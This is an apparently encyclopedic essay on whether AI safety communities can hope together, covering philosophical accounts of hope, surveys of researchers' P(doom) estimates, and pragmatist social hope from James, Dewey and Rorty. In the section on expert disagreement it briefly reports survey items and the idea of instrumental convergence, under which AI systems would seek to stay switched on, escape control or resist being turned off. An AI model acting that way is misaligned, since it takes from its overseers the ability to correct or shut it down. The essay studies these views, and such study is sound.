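# Collective hope in AI safety communities

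## Hope, probability and disagreement in AI safety communities

Collective hope is hope that people hold as members of a group acting together, not only as individuals. Philosophers have looked for it in protest movements, classrooms and democratic publics. They disagree about what it consists of, whether it impairs a group's judgement, and whether people working toward a distant goal need it.

The idea of collective hope is hard to apply to AI safety communities. These are overlapping networks of researchers, policy workers, campaigners and forum members who work to prevent AI catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They share this purpose but disagree widely about their chances of success. Some think catastrophe is unlikely but still worth guarding against, while others think it is nearly certain. Whether they can hope together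 depends first on how closely hope is tied to probability.

### The standard account of hope

Philosophers usually start from a two-part definition, known as the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) illustrates with papers from the 1960s by R. S. Downie and J. P. Day. A person hopes for an outcome when she wants it and believes it possible but not certain. In terms of credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim, the definition reads:

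A person hopes that *p* if and only if they want *p* and their credence in *p* is greater than 0 and less than 1.

Day held that hope requires only some degree of probability, "however small". Downie excluded outcomes that are logically possible but physically impossible, such as the dead rising tomorrow, but he also allowed improbable ones. Nearly all later writers on the question agree that hope requires no minimum probability.

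Hope therefore differs from optimism, which is the belief that an outcome is likely. Milona (2020), in *Hope and Optimism*, retells an example that the philosopher Ariel Meirav took from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Two prisoners, Andy and Red, both want to escape, and both put the chance at one in a thousand. Neither is an optimist, but Andy hopes while Red despairs. By the standard account, Red should also count as hoping, because he wants to escape and his credence of 0.001 is above zero. So desire and belief in possibility may be necessary for hope, but together they do not seem to be sufficient.

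Philosophers disagree about what Andy has that Red lacks. Meirav's own answer is that a hopeful person sees the outside forces on which the outcome depends (other people, nature, God) as good. Adrienne Martin objects that Red could see Andy as a force working in his favour and still despair. She proposes that the hopeful person treats the odds as good enough to permit planning and daydreaming about the outcome, and treats her desire for it as a reason to do these things. Andrew Chignell thinks the difference is one of attention, since Andy is disposed to dwell on the fact that escape is possible and Red on the fact that it is improbable. Milona and Katie Stockdale compare hope to perception. In their view, Andy sees the small chance as a reason to try, much as a frightened person sees a roller coaster as dangerous even if she believes it is safe.

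Philip Pettit suggests that the strong kind of hope consists in acting as if the outcome had a good chance, whatever one really thinks. Martin replied that hopeful people do not usually describe themselves that way, and that they take the chances as they are and find them good enough. The disagreement matters for any group that argues about probabilities, because a hopeful researcher sets her own estimate aside when she acts if Pettit is right, but can keep it in mind if Martin is.

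None of these writers says that hope must feel pleasant. Milona reports Stockdale's argument that fear always accompanies hope, because both depend on uncertainty, and that when the odds are poor, fear may be most of what a hopeful person feels. Hope rules out despair but not fear, so a frightened researcher can still be hopeful.

Psychologists often use the word "hope" differently from philosophers. C. R. Snyder's influential scale measures how well people think they can find routes to their goals and how motivated they feel to follow them, so scores rise with confidence. Hope in the philosophers' sense can remain after confidence has gone, so a low score would not show that it was missing. Whether hope at very long odds is *reasonable* is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Stockdale and Darrel Moellendorf among those who think rational hope needs some minimum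 probability.

### Sharing a hope and hoping together

The discussion so far concerns the hopes of individuals. In *Hope, Solidarity, and Justice*, Stockdale asks what changes when a hope seems to belong to a movement. Nearly everyone hopes to be happy, so we could call that hope widespread, but it would be odd to say that these people hope *together*, because each hopes for her own happiness and no group has formed around the goal. In Stockdale's view, people who hope for gender justice as part of the Me Too movement are different, because their hope seems to belong to the movement.

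Minimally shared hope, the first sort, can be strong and public. Stockdale's example is the hope for a coronavirus vaccine, which almost everyone in the world held when she was writing and which moved some people to act. For collective hope, she adds conditions about how the hope arises and spreads within a group. She has in mind cases like a woman who joins a march out of anger, with little hope for women's rights, and sees the prospect more favorably once she is among the other marchers.

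A sceptic could accept every detail of that story and still say that the march only caused many individual hopes. Stockdale thinks this misses how collective hope feels to the people who share it. That feeling is some evidence for collective hope, but people might feel the same way when hoping alongside others, even if the group itself has no hope. Either way, there is a difference between people who merely hope for the same thing and people who also act together and draw their hope from doing so.

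Most people who have thought about the matter presumably hope that AI will not wipe out humanity. This is a minimally shared hope, like the hope for a vaccine. AI safety communities could also have a collective hope, because many of their members act together in laboratories, campaigns and policy institutes.

### How far the credences diverge

AI safety communities have no formal membership. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its pessimism, argue with safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, with academic machine learning researchers, and with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Much of the argument takes place on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

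Members often state their views as a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating it, and that people include different scenarios under "doom", from extinction to permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 30 percent may therefore have different events in mind.

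The most recent group figures from these communities date from February 2026. Attendees of a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", and 59 of them allowed their answers to be published. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. Nine of the 59 gave 70 percent or more.

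The respondents were invited leaders, and ordinary forum members may think differently. One critic of the guest list guessed that it represented about 30 percent of the thinking in the field, which would make the true spread wider. Some of the spread comes from different interpretations of the wording. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and doubted that disempowerment would have to be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans would hold on reflection still had a major influence on it. People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6 percent of the variance.

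Individual researchers have given estimates across much the same range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three figures cannot be ranked because their periods and conditions differ. The same caution applies to the longer list in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which runs from zero for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the safety communities, through about 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 percent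 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

The disagreement dates back to at least 2021. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey that year of about 117 safety and strategy researchers, 44 of whom responded. Their median estimate was 20 percent that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and 30 percent that the same loss would occur because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A different survey from that time asked about existential catastrophe of any kind from AI. Its median was 10 percent, although the broader claim should have drawn higher estimates. Ten-point differences between such surveys probably mean little.

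Two remarks from that period suggest that members did not know one another's credences well. Before the results came out, a contributor to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gave their own answer to the question about safety research as about 4 percent and predicted a median of 6 percent. The actual median was more than three times that prediction. A commenter on the results recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey because they might make the community look "a bit weird". The commenter answered honestly anyway, but others may not have.

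### Why experts disagree

Severin Field tried to find out what lies behind the disagreement. For Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the evidence came from 111 people with experience of machine learning, most of them academics. He did not ask for a probability of doom. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The averages for six of the statements, before participants had read anything, were these:

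| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
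| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that its users control and the other as an agent that may escape control. The safety researchers leaned strongly towards the agent view, but there were very few of them. They made up 9.3 percent of the sample, which matches 8 people out of 86 but no whole number out of 111, so some participants probably skipped the question about their work. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, as it would be if seven people had answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The column is weak evidence of how safety researchers differ from other experts, and it does not show how much they differ among themselves.

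Field's preferred explanation is unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of his participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short passages to read, which barely changed their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result does not support his explanation. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the spread among the 59 leaders of 2026, who work on these ideas for a living and still ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

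### AI researchers in general

Figures for the wider AI profession describe a different population, though public debate often conflates the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a version of the question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent, because a minority with high estimates pulls up the mean. The organisers of that event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. The audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about extinction risk.

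Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are enthusiastic about what the field can achieve, and that results vary substantially with the phrasing of questions.

Newer studies show concern within the profession but do not repeat the extinction question. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In May and June 2026, experts forecasting for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median probability of 62 percent that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do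 $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Such an event could be far smaller than extinction, so this figure is not a P(doom).

### From credence to hope

On the standard account of hope, the spread in safety workers' estimates matters very little. Someone who gives catastrophe before 2100 a probability of 95 percent gives its avoidance 5 percent, which is more than enough for hope. All 59 leaders had credences strictly between zero and one, so all of them hope, assuming they want catastrophe avoided. The median respondent, who gave avoidance 75 percent, is also an optimist in the philosophers' sense, but the roughly one quarter of the group who put catastrophe at 50 percent or more are not. Even Yudkowsky's "almost 100 percent" is compatible with hope. Someone who put the risk at zero could not hope that catastrophe will be avoided, because they would already be certain of it.

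Like Andy and Red, two people can agree on the odds and differ in hope. Two researchers may both put the chance of success at one in ten, yet one may see in it a reason to start a new project while the other has despaired and keeps working out of duty or habit. A survey of credences would not distinguish them, so P(doom) is poor evidence of whether someone hopes or despairs.

It is unclear what members of AI safety communities must believe, want and do for the group to hope. Fifty-nine individual hopes might amount only to a minimally shared hope, like the hope for a vaccine. The members may also be hoping for somewhat different things. Blöser, Huber and Moellendorf, in *Hope in political philosophy*, note that a hope that climate change "will be managed" and a hope to keep warming below 1.5°C are warranted in different circumstances, and the leaders' interpretations of "disempowerment" differed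 at least as much. Perhaps a group can hope only if its members roughly agree on the odds, or perhaps it is enough that each member thinks the odds are worth acting on. Members who have despaired might prevent the group from hoping, or the others might hope on its behalf.

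## Pragmatist social hope from James to Rorty

The pragmatists give one reason to think a group can hope without agreeing on the odds. Pragmatism is a school of philosophy that began in the United States in the 1870s. Its members judge ideas mainly by the difference they make in practice. William James, John Dewey and, much later, Richard Rorty all denied that anything guarantees progress, but thought people could still work for it together. They disagreed about how closely such hope should follow the evidence.

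### James and the unsafe world

In *Pragmatism and Religion*, the last of his lectures on pragmatism, James (1907) asked what it means to call the salvation of the world possible. He let his listeners understand "salvation" in any way they liked, so the argument does not depend on his religious beliefs.

James used the example of a chicken. In the thinnest sense, a chicken is possible if nothing exists that would prevent it. It is concretely possible only if the idea of a chicken contains no contradiction, no boys, skunks or other enemies are around, and there is an actual egg. A sitting hen or an incubator makes the chicken more possible, and once every condition is present, the chicken is a fact. This kind of possibility comes in degrees, and people can investigate it by finding out which conditions exist and which are missing.

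James defined pessimism as the doctrine that the world's salvation is impossible, and optimism as the doctrine that it is inevitable. (His optimist is more confident than Milona's, who thinks only that a good outcome is likely.) Meliorism, the view James preferred, treats salvation as possible, and as more probable the more of its conditions exist. The pessimist's credence in salvation is 0, the optimist's is 1, and the meliorist's is anywhere between them, the range that the standard account of hope allows. James added that some of the conditions already exist and that our own action is one of the missing ones. A woman who has bought a lottery ticket can hope to win, but she cannot be a meliorist about the draw, because nothing she does now will affect it.

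To show why someone might prefer this to a guarantee, James imagined that the world's creator made people an offer before creating it. The world would not be certain to be saved. Its perfection would depend on each agent doing its "level best", and anyone who joined would have to trust the other agents as well as themselves. James thought most people would accept, because the world on offer is just like the one they already live in. He acknowledged that some would refuse, and that everyone has discouraged days when a guarantee looks better. He called those who refuse "morbid minds", which doesn't show that they are wrong, but he did not claim to have a proof. He held that faith decides such questions, and said he was willing to take the universe as really dangerous.

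James accepted that there would be "real losses and real losers". He quoted an ancient Greek epigram in which a drowned sailor urges others to set sail, because many ships came through the storm that sank his. Someone who hopes in this way accepts that she may fail, so she is not denying the danger.

The offer James describes is to work jointly with others. In his world, one person's wishes are only one condition among many, since other people have wishes too and nobody gets far without accommodating them. Anyone who joins is partly hoping in the other agents, so her hope is more than minimally shared, though James said little about how the agents would organise themselves. His condition that every agent do its best is also stricter than his tone suggests. If ten agents each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing their best, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35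 percent.

### Dewey and democratic experiment

James addressed individuals who were deciding whether to join, but Dewey was more interested in how people should work after joining. *Deweyan Pragmatism* uses religion to illustrate the contrast. It presents James as willing to take a religious belief at face value and judge it by its consequences, while Dewey wanted to know whether the belief could help a community deal with its problems.

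In *Reconstruction in Philosophy*, Dewey (1920) described meliorism as the belief that present conditions, whether good or bad, can be improved. He valued it because it gives people a reason to study the means of improvement and the obstacles to it. People have less reason to do this if they think the world is already good at bottom or beyond repair.

Dewey's method was experiment. A community notices a problem, tries a remedy, observes the consequences and revises the remedy or its understanding of the problem. He understood democracy as the way of life in which everyone affected can contribute to this process, with elections as only one part of it. In *Creative Democracy*, an address for his eightieth birthday written soon after war had broken out in Europe, Dewey (1939) warned Americans against treating democracy as a machine that would keep running if they voted. They would have to create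 it again by deliberate effort. He thought this possible because he had faith that ordinary people could judge intelligently under the right conditions. The philosopher of education Sarah Stitzlein has since drawn on these ideas to argue that schools can teach hope as a habit.

Dewey did not try to prove that democracy deserved this faith. Sanders, in *Rortyian Hope* (2009), quotes him asking whether we have any reason to prefer democracy except the belief that it gives more people a better quality of experience. Dewey could see no other reason. He also did not expect the experiment to finish. Gall explains in *Dewey and Rorty* that Dewey rejected the idea of a steady approach to perfection because each solution unsettles something and brings new problems. Dewey judged a change by whether it creates or closes off conditions for further growth.

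Gall also describes a less familiar side of Dewey, who thought that people hope because they are living creatures with endurance, curiosity and a love of action, not because reason has convinced them that success is probable. Dewey combined this with humility about "forces that go their way without our wish and plan". On this view, hope comes from temperament, and inquiry directs it. People can therefore stay hopeful when they think success is unlikely, without having to raise their estimate of it.

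Dewey's critics doubted that people could carry out the experiment well. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people corrupt even their purest visions of justice, and Hauptli (2026), in *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's "Creative Democracy"*, cites the historian Robert Westbrook's judgement that Dewey gave too little weight to the limitations of human nature. West, in *The American Evasion of Philosophy*, finds that Marx saw more clearly than Dewey how early industrial capitalism kept most people in Europe and America from taking part in democracy. These are serious objections to Dewey's confidence, but they do less damage to his method, because a community that experiments can discover that some of its members are corrupt or excluded, as long as someone is free to say so.

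### Rorty's argument for social hope

Rorty (1931–2007) considered himself a follower of Dewey but did not share Dewey's trust in scientific method. Social hope is a community's hope that its future can be better than its past. Rorty wrote about it mainly in *Achieving Our Country* (1998), lectures on the American Left, and *Philosophy and Social Hope* (1999), a collection of essays.

Rorty started from the claim that nothing guarantees progress. He rejected the guarantees people have sought in God's will, a moral law and laws of history, and he thought evolution has no destination. He did not rely on human nature either. According to IAI's *Why giving up Truth could save democracy*, he took from George Orwell the lesson that people have no indomitable core of freedom and dignity, because they are products of their society "all the way down". He thought liberal democracy was a lucky outcome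 and could end. Philosophy Now's *Richard Rorty's Pragmatic Patriotism* recounts that he admired Dewey and the poet Walt Whitman because they placed their hopes in people creating a just and classless society, not in anything eternal.

Rorty's account of inquiry is more radical. He saw no use in the common philosophical picture of knowledge as a mirror, in which a true belief correctly reflects how things are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), he held that we understand knowledge once we understand how people justify their beliefs to one another. He regarded ways of describing the world as tools, which no more represent the nature of things than an anteater's snout does and can be compared only in relation to a purpose. He therefore thought that truth gives inquirers no goal beyond justification, since they cannot measure how near they are to it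 except by collecting more and better reasons. He came to think that no general theory of truth was worth having, and he did not conclude that whatever a community agrees on is true.

Rorty looked to solidarity and storytelling to hold a common effort together when certainty is unavailable. Gall quotes him as saying that the most distinctive and praiseworthy human capacity is the ability "to trust and to cooperate with other people" so as to improve the future. People learn from stories what they are cooperating on. Sanders quotes Rorty's view that stories about what a nation has been and should try to be are attempts to "forge a moral identity" rather than attempts at accurate representation. Rorty thought philosophers had lost hope because they could not construct a plausible story of progress. In a line that opens Liberal Currents' *Lessons for the Left*, he compared national pride to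 self-respect, saying a country needs some of it to improve itself but too much makes it warlike.

The practical aim was to turn spectators into participants. In *Agents, Spectators, and Social Hope*, Kwiek reads Rorty's *Achieving Our Country* as a story about the practical uselessness of most leftist intellectuals in America. Rorty thought many of them had become skilled at describing what was wrong with the country but had stopped proposing laws that might change it.

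A person can accept some of these claims without the others. One can deny that progress is guaranteed and still think that inquiry discovers how things are, as most scientists presumably do. Rorty conceded that his politics do not follow from his account of knowledge. In *Philosophy and Social Hope*, he wrote that a fascist could be a pragmatist, in the sense of accepting most of what Dewey thought about truth, knowledge and morality. He added that if Nietzsche and Dewey had debated, their only real disagreement would have been about the value of equality and democracy.

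### What "hope in place of knowledge" means

Rorty gave the title "Hope in Place of Knowledge" to three essays in *Philosophy and Social Hope*, and it is easy to misread. In the explanation Sanders quotes, Rorty proposes the substitution only "in politics", and only for the sort of knowledge that "philosophers have usually tried to attain", meaning knowledge of permanent foundations. He was not proposing to replace economists' knowledge of unemployment or doctors' knowledge of vaccines. He described natural science as being in the business of predicting and controlling things, and he did not object to that.

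Rorty also did not claim that the future would turn out well. In a passage of *Achieving Our Country* that spread on social media years later, he warned that voters who felt abandoned would look for a strongman. Public Seminar (2019) connects the passage to his deeper fear of a world like Orwell's, in which the idea of liberal democracy has vanished. He did not assign probabilities to these fears, but they suggest that he was not an optimist. His hope is compatible with what the standard account calls low credence.

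Rorty's positive advice to his readers was to stop worrying about whether their beliefs were well grounded and start worrying about whether they had been imaginative enough to think of interesting alternatives. A reformer who took this advice would spend less time proving that equality is rationally required and more time describing a more equal society, so that others could see what it would be like and want it.

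### Is it only wishful thinking?

The obvious objection to Rorty's hope is that it has no foundations. Rorty (1992), in *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids*, quoted a conservative critic who called his view "cynical and nihilistic", and noted that the Left attacked him with equal vigour. A more careful critic, his friend Richard Bernstein, agreed that no permanent foundations exist but insisted that a community still has to sort better arguments and practices from worse ones. He thought Rorty wrote as if any attempt to do this must lead back to the search for foundations.

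Hope does not have to involve wishful thinking, which is believing something because one wants it to be true. Someone who openly puts the chance of success at 5 percent and works for success anyway has not let her wishes affect her estimate. But to distinguish her from a wishful thinker, we need a standard for judging the estimate that does not depend on the wish. Rorty's standard is justification to one's peers, whose agreement is a poor check if they share the wish.

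Rorty's best reply is to widen the circle of peers. Serendip Studio quotes his remark that seeking objectivity means "getting as much intersubjective agreement as you can manage", and those peers can include people who do not share the hope. Sanders defends him differently, arguing that the hopeful person should have reasons, which can be beliefs that support other beliefs for now and remain open to revision. This is sensible and answers the charge of wishful thinking, but it also concedes Bernstein's point, because it brings back the worry about whether beliefs are well grounded that Rorty had told his readers to drop. Sanders himself says that replacing knowledge with hope perhaps goes too far.

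History provides another check. Morgan, in *The Responsibility for Social Hope*, stresses that Rorty wanted narratives of the past to show "what we might reasonably hope could happen in the future". A community that has abolished slavery or widened the vote has evidence that it can reform itself. But the check is only as good as the history, and Morgan thinks Rorty's history was too kind to the United States. Rorty claimed that nobody who had lived in a liberal democracy would choose any other system, which overlooks the people who live in one and reject it. Such omissions are hard to notice for a storyteller who does not aim at accuracy.

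The sociologist Ruth Levitas disagrees that hope should be realistic. She regards Rorty's politics as little more than managerialism, and argues that people who call a proposal "unrealistic" are often presenting a political choice as a fact. Morgan accepts that calls for realism can be an excuse for changing nothing, but replies that hope for something that is in fact impossible can obstruct change by keeping people attached to a plan that will never work. Both could be right in politics, where it is often unclear what is impossible until someone has tried it.

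### Problems that hope cannot change

Politics may be a special case. If enough citizens believe that their country can be fairer, and act on that belief, it may become fairer partly as a result. Morgan describes sociologists' accounts of society as capable of affecting the society they describe. In engineering, whether a bridge will hold does not depend on what the engineers hope, and an equation for the load on a beam does not change the load.

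The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this worry about Rorty and science. In the first, science is the effort to let the world constrain our beliefs, so Rorty has denied the very idea of science. In the second, which the encyclopedia illustrates with the philosopher Bernard Williams, scientists who believed Rorty would lose their motive for careful work, and science would lose the usefulness that Rorty agreed it had.

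Rorty answered that the world acts on us causally but does not settle how we should describe it. He never denied that a bridge built on a bad calculation will fall whatever its engineers have agreed. But he thought that saying a good calculation "corresponded to reality" does not explain why it worked. He also admired scientific communities because their institutions encourage the free exchange of views. This shows that he was not against science, but not that a hopeful story helps anyone solve a technical problem, except by keeping people at work on it.

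James and Dewey offer a better account here, because neither supposed that people can make every outcome possible by hoping and working hard. James's conditions for success included our own action and "a gap that we can spring into", which the world has to provide. Dewey showed humility about the same limit.

All three philosophers died before AI safety communities took their present form, so applying their views to those communities is an extrapolation. Preventing AI catastrophe is partly a technical problem and partly a political one. Let *q* be the probability that researchers could find a workable way of keeping advanced AI safe in the time available, and let *r* be the probability that people do find and use it, given that they could. Leaving aside luck and the option of not building such systems, the chance of success is

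*P*(success) = *q* × *r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.2, so the chance of success is 8 percent. If shared hope brings in more researchers and makes rival companies more willing to cooperate, *r* might rise to 0.5 and the chance of success to 20 percent. Even if hope raised *r* to 1, the chance of success would be only 40 percent.

They can also raise *q* by slowing development, which would give researchers more time. Campaigners who want a complete halt hardly rely on a technical solution, and their hope is much like the hope for political reform that Rorty had in mind. His account therefore fits a campaigner for PauseAI better than a researcher testing whether a training method works. The researcher can hope that it works, but telling a story about her community won't affect whether it does.

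### What a community of forecasters can accept

Members of AI safety communities often try to state accurate probabilities and update them when the evidence changes. They could adopt James's meliorism with little change to this practice, because it allows any credence between 0 and 1. It focuses on the conditions of success, which people can list and check. A pessimistic researcher and a relaxed one could agree on these conditions and still disagree about how many remain unmet.

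People in AI safety who draw on James would have to reject some of his views. He held that belief in God counts as true if its effects, taken together, are good enough, but someone who wants accurate probabilities will not want a belief's usefulness to count towards its truth. His examples also assume that failure is partial. He treats each ideal that people realise as one moment in the world's salvation, and his drowned sailor can encourage others because other ships survived. Human extinction would leave nobody to encourage. When James praised adventure, he was describing people who accept a risk to themselves. He also said that we all wish to "minimize the insecurity of the universe", so a developer could not cite him as a reason to make it more dangerous for everyone else.

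Dewey's experimental method raises a similar difficulty. A community has to survive an experiment to learn from it, so nobody could revise a policy that had led to extinction. The method still applies to smaller failures, such as a safety technique that breaks down in testing, if they resemble a catastrophic one closely enough to teach something about it. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Dewey's test clearly supports the goal of preventing extinction, because extinction would end all further growth. His view that hope does not come from calculating the odds of success also suits people who want to estimate those odds honestly.

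Rorty's account of truth is much harder for AI safety communities to adopt, although it conflicts with their daily practice less than it first appears to. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64 and one of 70 percent scores 0.09, regardless of what the forecasters' colleagues thought. Rorty could have accepted this scoring method as a good tool for prediction.

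If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it. Members of AI safety communities can assess such a forecast only through arguments, track records on easier questions and one another's judgement, which is close to how Rorty thought all inquiry works. Yet most of them would say that they could all agree and still be wrong. Rorty could make sense of this through a cautionary use of the word "true", as a reminder that a belief we can justify to our present audience might not satisfy a better one. But after an extinction there would be no later audience to correct the mistake. A defender of Rorty could appeal to an imaginary audience that knows what happened, but it is simpler to say that the forecasters were wrong about the world.

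A forecaster who rejects Rorty's account of truth can still use his advice about imagination by thinking up more plans before estimating their chances. She can also share his admiration for trust and cooperation. She would probably want her community's stories about itself to be accurate, including the parts about failed research. Rorty could not have called her inconsistent, since he held that people who agree about truth can differ completely about what to hope for.

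## Hope as a habit that communities teach

James and Dewey described how hopeful people act but said little about how anyone learns to act that way. In *Learning How to Hope*, Stitzlein (2019) argues that people learn it through practice with others, and that schools and civic groups can provide the practice. If she is right, AI safety communities could teach their members to hope instead of waiting for them to feel hopeful.

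### Stitzlein's five elements

Stitzlein builds her account from five elements of pragmatism: inquiry, growth, truth, meliorism and habits. Inquiry comes first because she thinks hope often begins when people are stuck, and Dewey's experimental method gives them a way to go on. She writes in Kappan, an American magazine for educators, that the facts they need could range from the laws of physics to the history of the systems that hold them back.

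People grow by experimenting repeatedly. They set what Dewey called "ends in view", goals near enough to act on, and adapt or drop a goal when they learn it was a mistake. Templeton Ideas (2021) compares this kind of hope to a scientific hypothesis, which people act on, check against the results and adjust.

Stitzlein's meliorism is close to Dewey's, but she bases it on history, which she thinks contains significant evidence that people can improve things by working together. That evidence gives less support when the problem is new, such as controlling very capable AI systems.

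Habits connect the other elements of hope. For Dewey, a habit is a readiness to act in a certain way, and people can change their habits by reflecting on them. Stitzlein defines hope as a set of habits that dispose people to look for possibilities and to improve things for themselves and often for others. An earlier pragmatist dissertation, *Habits of Hope*, considers persistence, resourcefulness and courage.

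### Hope, feeling and grit

Stitzlein gives her own behaviour after Barack Obama's election in 2008 as an example of hope without the habit. She volunteered the day before his inauguration, but within a few months she was back on her couch, content to believe that things would improve. In Kappan she reports that about 8 million people answered Obama's call for citizen-led work, but that only about 5 percent of those who joined were still active two years later, despite a $30 million effort to revive the organisation.

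On the standard account, the people on their couches were still hoping, because they wanted a better country and thought it possible. Stitzlein calls their attitude simple optimism and reserves the word "hope" for people who are disposed to act. If hope includes acting by definition, active hopeful people are not evidence that hope causes action. Her definition also excludes ordinary cases such as hoping that a friend's medical test comes back clear, when there is nothing to do but wait. Its advantage for AI safety communities is that it does not require cheerfulness. A gloomy researcher who keeps looking for workable plans and testing them has the habit of hope.

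Hope in this sense resembles grit, the psychologist Angela Duckworth's term for passion and perseverance toward a long-term goal. Many American schools have tried to teach grit. Stitzlein admires perseverance but thinks that grit doesn't help people question their goals, and that it encourages them to endure bad conditions they could work with others to change.

Templeton Ideas illustrates the difference with a teacher whose students fall behind on online homework because they have no internet at home. An optimistic teacher expects the problem to pass. A teacher who believes in grit expects the students to find their own solutions. A teacher who hopes in Stitzlein's sense changes the format of the homework, and presumably changes it again if that fails. The example is a little unfair to grit, since a gritty teacher could also change the homework. Stitzlein's objection is stronger against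 schools that measure students' grit without asking why they have no internet.

### Why democracy needs the habit

Stitzlein wrote the book for Americans who had begun to despair of politics. In an interview with Young (2020), *Can Teaching 'Hope' Revive Democracy?*, she cited survey findings that citizens increasingly doubt they can influence policy and have become more supportive of authoritarian government. She thinks democracy depends on people who expect that taking part might make a difference, and that it supports their hope in turn by giving them places to compare their aims, find allies and object to decisions. She counts dissent as part of hoping, because frustrated citizens can turn their complaints into a social movement. People who give up and withdraw lose chances to learn that acting together can work.

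The argument partly applies to AI safety communities, although they do not govern themselves by elections. A newcomer who never sees an objection change a senior researcher's plan has little reason to think speaking up is worth the trouble.

### Teachers with low morale

Before writing the book, Stitzlein had applied the idea to teachers who struggled to keep up hope in themselves and their students, in *Meaningful Hope for Teachers in Times of High Anxiety and Low Morale* (Nolan and Stitzlein, 2011). Nolan and Stitzlein identified fatalism, passivity and a lack of persistent motivation as obstacles. They described hope as a way of living that combines reflection and intelligent action with imagination and gratitude. They advised teachers to form supportive communities of inquiry, cultivate habits of hope among students and practise "confirmation", which in the philosophy of education usually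 means seeing and encouraging the best in someone.

This is a lot to ask of people who are already anxious. Hytten (2011), in *Building and Sustaining Hope*, supported the pragmatist account but thought it needed two more habits, community building and activism against unjust systems. She held that teachers can sustain hope only if they act on both the individual and the systemic level. Her addition matters because low morale is sometimes an accurate response to a bad situation. If a school makes a teacher read lessons from a script she thinks harms her students, supportive colleagues may comfort her, but the script will stay until somebody challenges the people who imposed it.

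The COVID-19 pandemic led Stitzlein to change her account of hope. In *Teaching, Enacting, and Sustaining Hope in the Shadow of COVID-19*, Stitzlein (2022) says she had concentrated on political life and pushed aside personal despair, including rising rates of opioid addiction and suicide. She came to think this was a mistake because illness, bereavement and lost income affect what people can do as citizens. The closure of schools, parks and civic organisations also cut people off from places where they might have worked out what to hope for. They struggled even to decide whether to aim to eradicate the virus or to reduce the suffering it caused.

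Stitzlein still thinks hope should mainly concern the public good. But she now stresses that hoping takes time, energy and resources, which people have in unequal amounts, and that urging some people to be hopeful may be unfair or even harmful. This follows from treating hope as an activity. Someone can want an outcome and think it possible but be too exhausted to act. Under the standard account, that person still hopes, while Stitzlein's account implies that they have lost some of their ability to hope and may need other people's help to recover it.

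### McGeer on hoping well

In *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), the philosopher Victoria McGeer offers a theory of how that help works. She argues that hope arises when we can't bring about what we want by ourselves, since otherwise we would simply act. She regards hope as essential to being a human agent and asks how people can hope well. Most of her examples come from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*.

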